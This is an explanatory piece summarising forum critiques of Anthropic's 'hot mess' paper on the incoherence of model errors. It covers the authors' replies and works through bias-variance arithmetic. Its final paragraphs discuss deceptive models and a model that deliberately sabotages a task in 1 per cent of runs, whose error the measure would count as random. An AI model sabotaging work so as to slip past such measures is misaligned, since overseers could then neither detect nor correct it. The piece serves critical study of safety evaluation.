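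In the forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the paper's measure of coherence doesn't show how dangerous a model is. If a model's variance is 0.001 and its bias is 0.000001, nearly all of its error is random, but that is no reason to think it won't pursue harmful goals coherently. A broken program that always prints the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments.

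The arithmetic of the programming tests supports the first objection. If code passes a given test in a share p of runs, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). The random share of the error, which is the variance divided by the error, is therefore p, the pass rate. On a test that a model passes 99 per cent of the time, 99 per cent of its error counts as random because it seldom fails. This doesn't explain the result for longer reasoning, where accuracy hardly differed.

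*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation of that result. A short chain of plausible reasoning may justify only one or two of the options, while a long chain can justify more. The extra scatter would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models. The comparison within each question doesn't rule this out. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure lumps together failures with different causes and remedies.

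One of the paper's authors replied under RobertM's post, conceding that the accompanying blog post was sloppy and saying it has since been revised. In another reply, the team called "coherence" a confusing word for the consistency of errors across samples. The author defended the paper itself, saying that model size and incoherence rose together in two of its three kinds of evidence and that the link between incoherence and task length was extremely robust. The author also denied that the paper assumes away deceptive models, because a model that consistently works towards an unwanted outcome would show up as bias.

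That answer covers a model that misbehaves in most runs. But a model that deliberately sabotaged a task in 1 per cent of runs would pass the relevant test in the other 99 per cent, and the measure would count 99 per cent of its error as random. The result also depends on the decoding temperature. If a model answers a question in one token and, at T = 1, gives the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time and the right answer otherwise, then 40 per cent of its squared error is variance. At T = 0, with the same weights, it is wrong every time and all of its error is bias.
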